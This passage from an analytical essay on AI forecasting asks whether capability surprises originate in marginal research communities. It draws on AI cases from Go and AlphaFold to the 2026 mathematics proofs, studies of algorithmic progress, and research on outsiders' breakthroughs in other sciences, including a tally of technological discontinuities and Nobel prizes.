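The spread of the outsiders' methods is better documented. In *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) sorted about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors into topics. For every year from 1980 to 2008, they counted the people who had written on each pair of topics, then grouped years with similar patterns into four periods. The second period, from 1989 to 1994, coincides with a set of contests funded by the US government. In one series, teams had to extract facts from news messages, and only those who entered a system could attend the workshop. In another, programs answered spoken questions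 about flights. Anderson and colleagues found that these contests brought new researchers into the field and connected its early topics to the later probabilistic ones. Speech researchers largely left when the contests ended.

The timing doesn't prove that the contests caused the change, because computers were getting faster and shared datasets were growing in the same years. Jelinek had asked DARPA in 1987 to support a national collection of language data. But the contests and the data collection had public budgets and start dates, which makes them easier to follow than a change of opinion among linguists.

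### Go and protein structure

Go programs were weak for decades because nobody could write a good rule for judging a position. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann avoided the problem by having a program finish the game at random many times and count the wins. Rémi Coulom combined this with a search tree in 2006 and called the result Monte Carlo tree search. The best-known rule for growing the tree came from Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, in Budapest, in the same year. The program tries the move with the highest value of

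wᵢ/nᵢ + c√(ln N / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of times it has tried move i, wᵢ is the number of wins that followed, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. The fraction favours moves that have done well, while the square root favours moves the program has hardly examined. With c = 1, a move with 60 wins in 100 tries scores 0.82 and a move with 5 wins in 10 tries scores 1.19, so the program looks at the less familiar one next.

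Coulom had little money and worked in a field whose papers mostly went to small conferences on computer games. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, had plenty of money and prestige. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. The networks learned from about 30 million positions in human games and from games the program played against itself. The version DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2016 could run its search on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

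People carried the idea from one place to the other. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta, and Coulom had co-supervised the doctorate of Aja Huang, another of AlphaGo's main authors. Even so, Coulom did not expect the result so soon. He told *Wired* in 2014 that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms, but it took less than two. He knew tree search as well as anyone, but the other half of the system came from deep learning, so a forecaster who had asked only him would have been badly wrong.

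AlphaFold looks similar but fails the test. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked research groups to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. The score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

where P₁ is the percentage of the chain that the prediction places within 1 ångström of its true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

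The idea was to compare related proteins to find which amino acids touch. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that vary together are probably neighbours. Chris Sander's group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg tried this in 1994 with modest success. One problem was that if A touches B and B touches C, A and C also vary together even if they don't touch. In 2009 the statistical physicist Martin Weigt and colleagues published a way to separate direct from indirect links. Neither group meets the requirement of two measures, because Sander's laboratory was at the centre of the field and Weigt's group, though from another discipline, published in a leading journal.

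For a decade, the best scores on the hardest proteins in the biennial structure prediction contest had been around 40 or lower. AlphaFold raised them to nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020. Because the earlier trend was so flat, measuring the jump in years of previous progress can give an arbitrarily large number. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had competed in the 2018 contest, gave a more sober estimate at the time. He thought the field had made about two contests' worth of progress in one, which puts the 2018 jump at only about two years. The 2020 result was a much bigger surprise.

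AlphaFold is also only weak evidence that new capabilities come from the groups with the most computing power. DeepMind said that training the 2020 version took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks. A well-funded university could have paid for that, and the protein structures were public. In 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington came close to AlphaFold's accuracy after hearing an outline of how it worked. DeepMind's advantage seems to have come more from its large full-time team with deep learning experience than from its hardware.

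### An unpopular bet and a fast follower

GPT-3 predicts the next word of a text, and users give it a task by describing the task or showing a few examples. OpenAI had already tried this with GPT-2 in 2019, so under the rule OpenAI was both originator and builder. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, which makes it hard to call the company marginal.

The marginal opinion was that making models bigger would keep making them better. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI, including the physicists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, reported that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations and landed close to the predicted line. The line did not show which tasks a model could do at each level of error, and people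 were startled by those abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time.

There is little record of what language researchers expected before GPT-3. Neural networks had not been central to their field. In the topic map by Anderson and colleagues, which runs to 2008, neural networks share a topic with human cognition, in a group with dialogue and prosody. Two years after GPT-3, Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers and found that only 17% thought scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. A forecaster looking for neglected communities would have missed GPT-3, because OpenAI held a minority view but was very well funded. Forecasters should therefore track unpopular views at rich laboratories separately.

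With R1, the idea went the other way. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024 but published few details of its training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and explained its method. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Attempt i receives the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

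where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group of attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for the December version of o1.

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, when investors decided that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. DeepSeek's R1 may not have been a capability surprise, since OpenAI's o1 could already do the same things, but people were surprised by who had built it and how cheaply. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The company was not poor by most standards, because it grew out of a hedge fund that had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before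 American export controls, far more than a university department could hope to get.

### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, or about 234 problems, 6% of those attempted. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on 20 November, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved within six months.

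Many mathematicians had expected nothing like the zeta-function result. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of it as "complete science fiction". Such reactions are not forecasts, and people who volunteer a comment may be more shaken than most. The title of Epoch AI's earlier interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, gives some idea of the mood among close observers. Christian Szegedy, an early forecaster of AI mathematics who worked on theorem-proving himself, was an exception.

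Szegedy's specialty, formal proof, is the obvious candidate for a marginal community in this case. For decades, a small group of logicians and computer scientists had been writing proofs in formal languages that a computer can check line by line. One such language, Lean, started at Microsoft Research in 2013, and most mathematicians ignored it. Specialist companies later trained AI systems on Lean. One of these companies, Harmonic, produced Lean-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, the same number that general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved.

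A year later, the largest batch of new results came from a general model at one of the richest laboratories. OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That covers running the model but not training it, which a specialist group could not have afforded. Nobody has given specialists the same problems and budget, so it isn't certain that the general approach is better in itself.

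The Lean specialists still mattered. About 156 of OpenAI's results, or 42%, come with complete Lean proofs, and human referees would have needed years to check those results without Lean. Someone following only the Lean community would have learned how AI proofs would be verified, but not which laboratory would produce them.

The case does not fit because OpenAI was also the originator. Its researchers applied a language model to formal theorem-proving in 2020, and some of the model's proofs entered an existing library of formal mathematics. Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI was outside mathematics in both discipline and venue, but central to AI.

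The ideas inside the proofs have a different history from the idea of building the model. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun that few people outside the specialism would have read. So some ideas did reach a rich laboratory from small communities, through the model's training or its reading, without anyone hiring the people who had them. Other steps may be new. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to use the papers' "clever new ideas" once they understand them. If models are starting to originate methods, future codings will need to allow for originators outside any community.

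### How far the pattern holds

One case in six fits the full pattern. AlphaFold would also fit if we accepted originators who were marginal on a single measure. GPT-3 would fit if we went one step further back, because Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal was training neural networks to predict words by the early 2000s, when few others were interested. R1 and the proofs of 2026 descend from the same work, so they would fit too. But adding these three would mostly count the revival of neural networks three more times, and that revival suggested the pattern in the first place.

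The evidence is stronger for the claim about where capabilities arrive. In every case but R1, the builder was among the best-equipped groups working on the problem, although AlphaFold's builder made little use of that advantage. Industry-wide figures also support the claim. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of notable new models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. A model can qualify as notable by having many users, which favours companies with products to sell. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the very largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

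Universities still produce more of the unusual ideas. Liang, Zhuang, Zou and Acuna compared 25 years of AI papers and found in 2024 that purely industrial teams were several times more likely to produce a record-setting model, while purely academic teams were several times more likely to combine ideas in atypical ways. Joint teams looked more like the industrial ones. Atypical papers can be wrong or useless, but the finding supports a weaker version of the pattern, in which ideas often come from people with less computing power. It does not support the stronger version about marginal communities, since many academic authors work in famous departments and publish in the best venues.

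### Where the efficiency gains came from

Famous systems are a small and biased sample of progress, so another approach is to ask which changes reduced the compute needed to train AI and who came up with them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely used estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements make up that number. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C).

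They removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Most turned out to be worth less than a factor of 2, and together the improvements gave less than a factor of 10. Two changes were different because their value grew with the amount of computing. One was the replacement of the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word after another, by the Transformer, which lets every word draw on the others directly. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the rebalancing for 3.7, out of a total of 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their share has to be worked out in logarithms:

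ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360) = 7.17/8.12 = 88%

The Transformer came from Google in 2017 and the rebalancing from DeepMind in 2022. On this evidence, the changes that mattered most came from two of the richest laboratories in the field. However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from small models. The largest they trained had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The efficiency gains they account for also total well short of 22,000-fold.

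Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, credit better data instead. They trained models with the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Their period starts after the Transformer, which explains much of the difference from Gundlach and colleagues, and they also worked at small scale. Cleaning and selecting text rarely attracts as much attention as a new architecture, and forecasters who watch only for new architectures will miss the progress it brings.

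Improvements that bring large gains only at scale may explain why capabilities arrive at rich laboratories even when the ideas are public. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a technique might reduce the compute needed by 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by 75% in one of 10²⁵. A university group that tried it at the smaller scale might give up because the gain would be too small to distinguish from noise. A disappointing small experiment is therefore only weak evidence against an idea, and gains found in small experiments may not carry over to large models.

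Experiments also cost money. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental computing)^0.45

A group with as many researchers as a leading laboratory but a hundredth of its computing power would progress about an eighth as fast (100^−0.45). The exponents are assumptions, but almost any reasonable choice leaves that group far behind.

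Recent statements from Anthropic might seem to suggest otherwise. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Part of the gain came after the initial training on text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models predicted text almost equally well, but better reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that R1 made famous, raised their scores on Anthropic's capability index from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

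Some readers concluded that smaller developers could now catch up. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, feared that this would happen soon or already had, which would undermine treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. Running 10²⁶ operations is also expensive. At a typical 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, an Nvidia H100 chip would need about 70 million hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The 10²⁶ operations are also about 30 times the computing used for R1's underlying model. Kaplan himself called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

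The disclosure also affects how forecasters should read existing estimates. Epoch AI separates the contribution of software from that of computing by comparing models' capabilities with the computing used to train them. Laboratories usually keep the amount of computing secret, and Kaplan says outsiders have tended to overestimate it for Claude. If the overestimates have grown over time, such analyses will have attributed gains from algorithms to computing. Forecasters who relied on them may have focused too much on chip purchases and too little on research inside the large laboratories.

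## Counting outsider breakthroughs in other sciences

AI has had too few well-documented surprises to give a reliable rate, but other sciences have had many more breakthroughs. Several groups of researchers have counted how many came from outsiders or compared outsiders' work with insiders'. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "outsider" can mean a young scientist, a chemist answering a biology question, a member of a small team or someone who has just changed subject. None of the large studies measures the share of breakthroughs that marginal groups produced, which is the number a forecaster wants. Two lists of major advances suggest that this share is about 5% on a strict definition and 35% on a loose one.

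### A dispute about X-ray astronomers

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh tested the idea on X-ray astronomy, a field that grew quickly from the early 1960s, when rockets began carrying sensitive detectors above the atmosphere. Earlier writers had called scientists marginal for being young, new to the field or outside the leading universities. Gieryn and Hirsh looked for traits like these among the field's innovators. They concluded that marginal scientists had not been more innovative in general, and that the word "marginal" covered too many different situations to be very useful.

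In a two-page response in 1984, *Is the marginality effect all that marginal?*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reanalysed the data and defended the effect. Handberg (1984) joined the argument with *Response To Gieryn And Hirsh*, and Gieryn and Hirsh replied to both critics.

The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from one small specialty, and small samples often allow both readings. Suppose that 8 of 30 newcomers and 12 of 70 established astronomers made an important innovation (these numbers are invented). The newcomers succeeded more often, at 27% against 17%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. Now suppose that three other signs of marginality each showed a gap of the same size. None of the four gaps would be statistically significant on its own, but a test that combined them would find a pattern that chance would produce only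 about 3% of the time. The combined test assumes that the signs are independent, which is doubtful because young scientists are usually newcomers too.

Riccardo Giacconi, whose group discovered the first X-ray source outside the solar system in 1962, illustrates the problem of defining an outsider. His home discipline, cosmic-ray physics, was far from astronomy, and he worked for a private company in Massachusetts. But the US Air Force was paying for the rockets, and Bruno Rossi, an eminent MIT physicist, had encouraged the work.

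Astronomy had depended on well-connected physicists before. DeVorkin (2009), in *Back to the Future*, describes how Albert Michelson wanted to measure the apparent size of stars by combining light from two separated mirrors. In the 1890s the director of Lick Observatory was reluctant to give him time on its largest telescope. George Ellery Hale later had the device built for the new 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson, over his staff's objections, and astronomers there used it to measure Betelgeuse in 1920. Although Michelson had won a Nobel Prize in physics by then, he still needed the help of an insider with a large telescope.

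Simonton also studied another kind of marginality, the lack of formal credentials. *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own publications, reports a reanalysis of 301 historical geniuses in which creators with slightly less education than a bachelor's degree became the most eminent. However, most of them lived before research degrees were common. Everyone in the sample was also already famous, so the result doesn't show how many people with the same education achieved nothing.

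### Solving other people's problems

Companies that cannot solve a technical problem sometimes offer a prize to anyone who can. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 such challenges involving more than 12,000 scientists, who solved about three in ten. Participants who described themselves as further from the problem's field were more likely to win. Women, whom the paper treated as socially marginal in science, did significantly better than men.

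This is some of the clearest evidence that distance can help, but the problems were unusual. A company has little reason to pay for an answer its own specialists already have, so the obvious methods had probably failed before the challenge opened. Scientists also chose which challenges to enter. A physicist will usually ignore a food chemistry problem unless an idea from physics looks likely to work. The distant scientists who submitted solutions may therefore have had better ideas than distant scientists in general. In AI, the closest parallel would be a well-defined problem on which the main laboratories have been stuck for some time.

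Outsiders may also hesitate to enter a field while a powerful insider dominates it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) tested this by comparing the subfields of 452 prominent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields that had not lost a star. After a death, the star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited and to come from people who had not worked in the subfield before.

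Because early deaths have little to do with the state of a subfield, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of insiders and outsiders. But the newcomers were outsiders only to a narrow topic, so a well-funded biologist from a nearby lab would count. The 8.6% is also an increase in the number of papers, not a share of breakthroughs. It would take non-collaborators from 50 papers a year on the topic to about 54. Forecasters can infer from Azoulay and colleagues that a dominant figure's departure may make a subfield more open to new ideas.

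### Unusual papers and small teams

In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, Feng Shi and James Evans looked for outsiders in tens of millions of papers and patents. Their model predicted which keywords would appear together and which journals a paper would cite together. A paper counted as surprising if the model gave its combination of keywords or cited journals a low probability. Surprising papers were more likely to reach the top 10% by citations. They came most often from scientists in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one, and less often from individuals or teams with a broad mix of expertise.

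The top 10% is a low bar for a breakthrough, because one paper in ten clears it by definition. The data also cover only published work. An outsider has to convince referees in an unfamiliar field, so published distant work may be better than distant work as a whole.

Citation counts have another limitation. They measure attention, and a paper can attract a lot of it without changing the direction of a field. Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, used a disruption score to measure such changes:

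D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers largely stopped citing the earlier work, and a negative score means they usually cited the paper together with it. One of the founding papers of complexity science, on how systems drift into a critical state on their own, scores 0.86. The paper reporting the first laboratory observation of Bose-Einstein condensation, a state of matter physicists had predicted some seventy years earlier, scores −0.58. Both papers have more than 8,000 citations.

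Lin and colleagues rated papers as unusual when they cited pairs of journals that rarely appear together. For each pair, they calculated

z = (observed − expected)/σ

where the expected count comes from shuffling citations at random and σ is the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. A pair that should appear 50 times by chance, give or take 10, but appears only 20 times has a z of −3. Papers built on such pairs were nearly twice as likely to disrupt their field as conventional ones. The scores took ten years or longer to settle, which makes them a poor guide to recent work.

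Across all the papers, though, the correlation between being conventional and being disruptive was only −0.05, so conventionality accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in disruptiveness. A forecaster who knew only that a paper had unusual references could infer very little about how disruptive it was. Unusual references are also an unreliable sign of an outsider, because insiders can read widely too.

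In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and Evans had already applied the disruption score to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams tended to disrupt existing work and large teams to develop it. Small teams often have less money, but they may have high standing, as when two Nobel laureates write together. The score may also favour papers with short reference lists. If a paper cites only five earlier works, later authors have few chances to cite one of them alongside it, which keeps nⱼ low. Small teams that cite less would look more disruptive for this reason alone.

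### The pivot penalty

Ryan Hill and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result in *Nature* in 2025. They measured how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work, using millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, did the same for the author's other recent papers and treated the two sets of counts as vectors, a and b. The size of the move, or pivot, is

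φ = 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|)

The size of a pivot is 0 if the author goes on citing the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the new paper cites none of the journals the author cited before. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. Hill and colleagues found this "pivot penalty" in almost every field, and it had grown over five decades. It also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, when even scientists from distant fields had a good reason to switch.

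Some of the penalty may come from reputation. Newcomers to a field know fewer of its members, who may overlook their papers even when the ideas are good. But the penalty is large, and reputation may not explain all of it.

The study also concerns individuals who change research direction, whereas many marginal communities keep working on the same topics. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, for example, became marginal because AI research moved away from neural networks, and their own pivots were mostly small. The pivot penalty is a reason to doubt newcomers to AI who have little experience with the methods they are using, but a much weaker reason to doubt neglected specialists.

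### How outsiders can do worse on average and still matter

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different kinds of distance. The scientists whom Shi and Evans identified had usually brought something they knew well to readers who did not know it. A physicist who publishes a physical method for biologists and still cites physics journals makes only a small pivot by Hill and colleagues' measure. Prize-winners can likewise apply what they already know to a company's problem. Researchers who abandon their old methods lose the expertise that might have made them useful in the new field.

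Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* describes insiders as better at working theories out in detail, but says they become attached to those theories and may not see when to abandon them. But insiders may also be quicker to notice that something is wrong. According to *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), a decade or more of training gives them such firm expectations that a violation stands out.

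RNA interference, a process in which cells use RNA to switch off particular genes, illustrates this. *Emergence of breakthroughs* (Chai and Fleming, 2011) recounts how plant biologists in 1990 gave petunias extra copies of a pigment gene, expecting darker flowers, and found that some came out white. Researchers working on fungi saw a similar effect in 1992, but nobody immediately connected the two. The trigger was double-stranded RNA, which had no role in the standard account of how genes work. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello identified it in worms in 1998 and shared a Nobel Prize in 2006. The plant biologists could recognise the anomaly only because they knew exactly what colour to expect, and the explanation came from experts on another organism.

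Statistics provides another way to reconcile the findings. If outsiders' work varies more in quality, they can do worse on average, and worse in the top 5%, but better among the very rarest successes. To see how rare those would have to be, suppose that the quality of papers follows a bell curve in both groups. Insiders have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If outsiders have a standard deviation of 1.5, their mean must be −1.57 to reproduce the rates of 7.4% and 2.2% that Hill and colleagues found. The chances of exceeding a threshold t are then

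insiders: Q(t)

outsiders: Q((t + 1.57)/1.5)

where Q is the upper tail of the standard bell curve. The two chances are equal at a t of about 3.15, a level that one insider paper in 1,200 exceeds. Above that level, outsiders have the better chance. If their standard deviation is only 1.3, they overtake insiders at about one paper in 21,000.

These standard deviations are assumptions, and real citation data do not follow a bell curve. Still, the calculation suggests that greater variation can offset outsiders' disadvantage only among extremely rare successes. A study of the top 10% or even the top 1% of papers might miss the effect entirely, while a list of famous breakthroughs might consist almost entirely of the rare successes where it appears.

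Outsiders' share of breakthroughs also depends on how many attempts they make. If outsiders make 80% of the attempts and succeed a quarter as often as insiders, they will account for half of all successes, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4.

### Three famous outsiders

The freedom that helps outsiders find new ideas can also make it harder for them to win acceptance. *Deconstructing the Outsider Puzzle* (Cattani, Ferriani and Lanza, 2017) examines this problem through John Harrison, a self-taught English craftsman who spent fifty years on a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude. The board that judged his work included academic astronomers, whose discipline favoured a rival method based on the Moon. Cattani and colleagues use Harrison as an illustration and do not test how often outsiders succeed. The best-known modern cases do not show how often they succeed either, and each outsider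 in them was marginal by some measures but not by others.

Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912, came from outside geology. He had a doctorate in astronomy and worked as a meteorologist. He noted that coastlines, rocks and fossils matched on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and argued that the continents had once been joined. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea. They objected, with good reason, that the forces he suggested were much too weak to move a continent.

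Wegener died in 1930, and the decisive evidence came in the 1960s. Surveys of the sea floor found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, as expected if new crust formed at the ridges and spread outwards. Much of this evidence came from large oceanographic institutions with navy funding. Someone who had backed Wegener from the start would have been right that the continents move but wrong about the cause, and would have waited about fifty years for the decisive evidence.

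Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were marginal in both publication venues and funding. Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979, and Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him two years later. In a study of 100 patients, they found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. Most specialists at the time blamed ulcers on excess acid. Neither man had a reputation in gastroenterology or a large research grant, and Australia's gastroenterology society rejected their abstract in 1983.

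But the field did not ignore them for long. *The Lancet* printed letters from them in 1983 and their full paper in 1984. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium. That was a long wait for patients, but doctors had reason to want trials showing that killing the bacteria kept ulcers from coming back.

Katalin Karikó was marginal mainly because she lacked funding. At the University of Pennsylvania, she wanted to use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, as a medicine. She repeatedly failed to win grants, and the university demoted her in 1995. One obstacle was that lab-made RNA provoked a strong immune reaction. In 2005, Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that replacing uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a slightly altered version largely prevented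 the reaction. *Nature* rejected the paper, but *Immunity*, a leading specialist journal, published it.

Karikó worked within her own discipline at a wealthy university, with a colleague who had research funding, so she would not have passed the two-measure test for the AI cases. Her work does resemble the pattern in which an idea starts in a poorly funded group and becomes a product elsewhere. Moderna and BioNTech, which worked with Pfizer, both used modified RNA in their COVID-19 vaccines.

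Insiders can also have their results rejected. In 1925 Cecilia Payne, a doctoral student at Harvard, calculated that hydrogen was far more abundant than metals in the atmospheres of stars. Henry Norris Russell, a leading American astronomer, told her that this was "clearly impossible", and she described her own result as almost certainly not real. Payne had limited freedom to choose her research because she was a woman, but she had trained with leading theorists in Cambridge and was using the world's best collection of stellar spectra. Russell accepted her result in 1929, when several other lines of evidence supported it. DeVorkin considers Russell's earlier advice prudent, because Payne had to assume that all elements behaved alike.

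### Two lists and a range

Stories like these are easy to remember, so they make outsiders seem more common than they are. Estimating outsiders' share of breakthroughs requires a list compiled without regard to who made each advance. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten large jumps, each equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. The ten Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine from 2001 to 2010 provide a similar number of biomedical discoveries.

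The table rates the people or organisation behind each advance on venues, money and home discipline, the same measures used for the AI cases. The strict definition of an outsider still requires at least two measures, while the loose one requires only one. A shared prize counts if any of the winners qualifies. Moving from one branch of laboratory biology to another does not count as changing discipline, because counting it would make a great many molecular biologists outsiders.

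| Advance | Who made it | Marginal on |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (height) | Egyptian royal court | None |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 (ship size) | Isambard Kingdom Brunel and partners | None |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 (message speed) | Cyrus Field's company | Discipline |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 (message speed) | Field and partners | None |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (altitude) | Krupp | None |
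| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (travel speed) | Alcock and Brown, in a Vickers aircraft | None |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 (span) | Othmar Ammann, Port of New York Authority | None |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 (explosive power by weight) | Manhattan Project | Discipline |
| Intercontinental missile, 1958 (delivery speed) | State missile programmes | None |
| High-temperature superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Groups in Houston and Alabama | Money |
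| Control of cell division (2001 prize) | Hartwell, Hunt, Nurse | None |
| Organ development and cell death (2002) | Brenner, Horvitz, Sulston | None |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (2003) | Lauterbur, Mansfield | Discipline |
| Smell receptors (2004) | Axel, Buck | None |
| Ulcer bacterium (2005) | Marshall, Warren | Venues, money |
| RNA interference (2006) | Fire, Mello | None |
| Gene targeting in mice (2007) | Capecchi, Evans, Smithies | Money |
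| Viruses causing cervical cancer and AIDS (2008) | zur Hausen, Barré-Sinoussi, Montagnier | None |
| Protection of chromosome ends (2009) | Blackburn, Greider, Szostak | None |
| In vitro fertilisation (2010) | Edwards | Money |

Some of these ratings need explaining. Cyrus Field was a paper merchant when he took up the Atlantic cable, and his chief electrician had trained as a surgeon. By 1866, after more than a decade in the business, Field was no longer an outsider. The Manhattan Project's physicists were new to explosives but had about $2 billion to spend. The two groups behind YBCO, a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance above the temperature of liquid nitrogen, knew superconductivity well but had small laboratories compared with IBM's. IBM had discovered the first materials of this general type a year earlier.

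Among the prize-winners, Paul Lauterbur was a chemist and Peter Mansfield a physicist, and both were working on problems in medicine. In 1980 reviewers at the National Institutes of Health advised Mario Capecchi to drop the gene-targeting part of his grant proposal, but he paid for the work with money meant for other projects. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and his colleague Patrick Steptoe in 1971, so they relied on private funding.

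The counts are as follows:

| List | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Technological discontinuities | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Nobel Prizes in medicine | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Both | 1 of 20 (5%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

With only 20 cases, the uncertainty is large. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would run from almost zero to 25% for the strict share and from 15% to 59% for the loose one. The ratings are also uncertain. For example, *Nature* at first rejected Lauterbur's paper on imaging, and counting that as marginality by venue would double the strict share to 10%.

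The lists also select for different kinds of people. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and most of its technological records are for size, height or speed, which usually require a large budget. The Nobel committee tends to reward whoever made the original discovery rather than the company that turned it into a treatment, so its list should contain more outsiders. It does contain slightly more, but one extra case in ten could easily be chance.

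By the same definitions, outsiders originated two of the six AI surprises on the strict count and four on the loose one. These shares are higher, but the AI cases were selected from famous ones, and one of the two strict cases is OpenAI, which was well funded. The 20 cases from other fields are a better starting point for AI forecasting. If "marginal" means both poor and excluded from the main venues, a forecaster should expect roughly one major advance in 20 to come from such groups. A figure near one in three is reasonable only if "marginal" also includes well-funded people from another discipline.

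Neither list records how many outsiders there are, so we can't tell whether they produce more than their share of breakthroughs. Most laboratories have much less money than the leaders in their field, so the outsiders' 35% on the loose definition could well be less than their share of all researchers. The lists also leave out every failed outsider claim, so nobody can use them to calculate a particular group's odds of success.

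## Reading publication and citation signals

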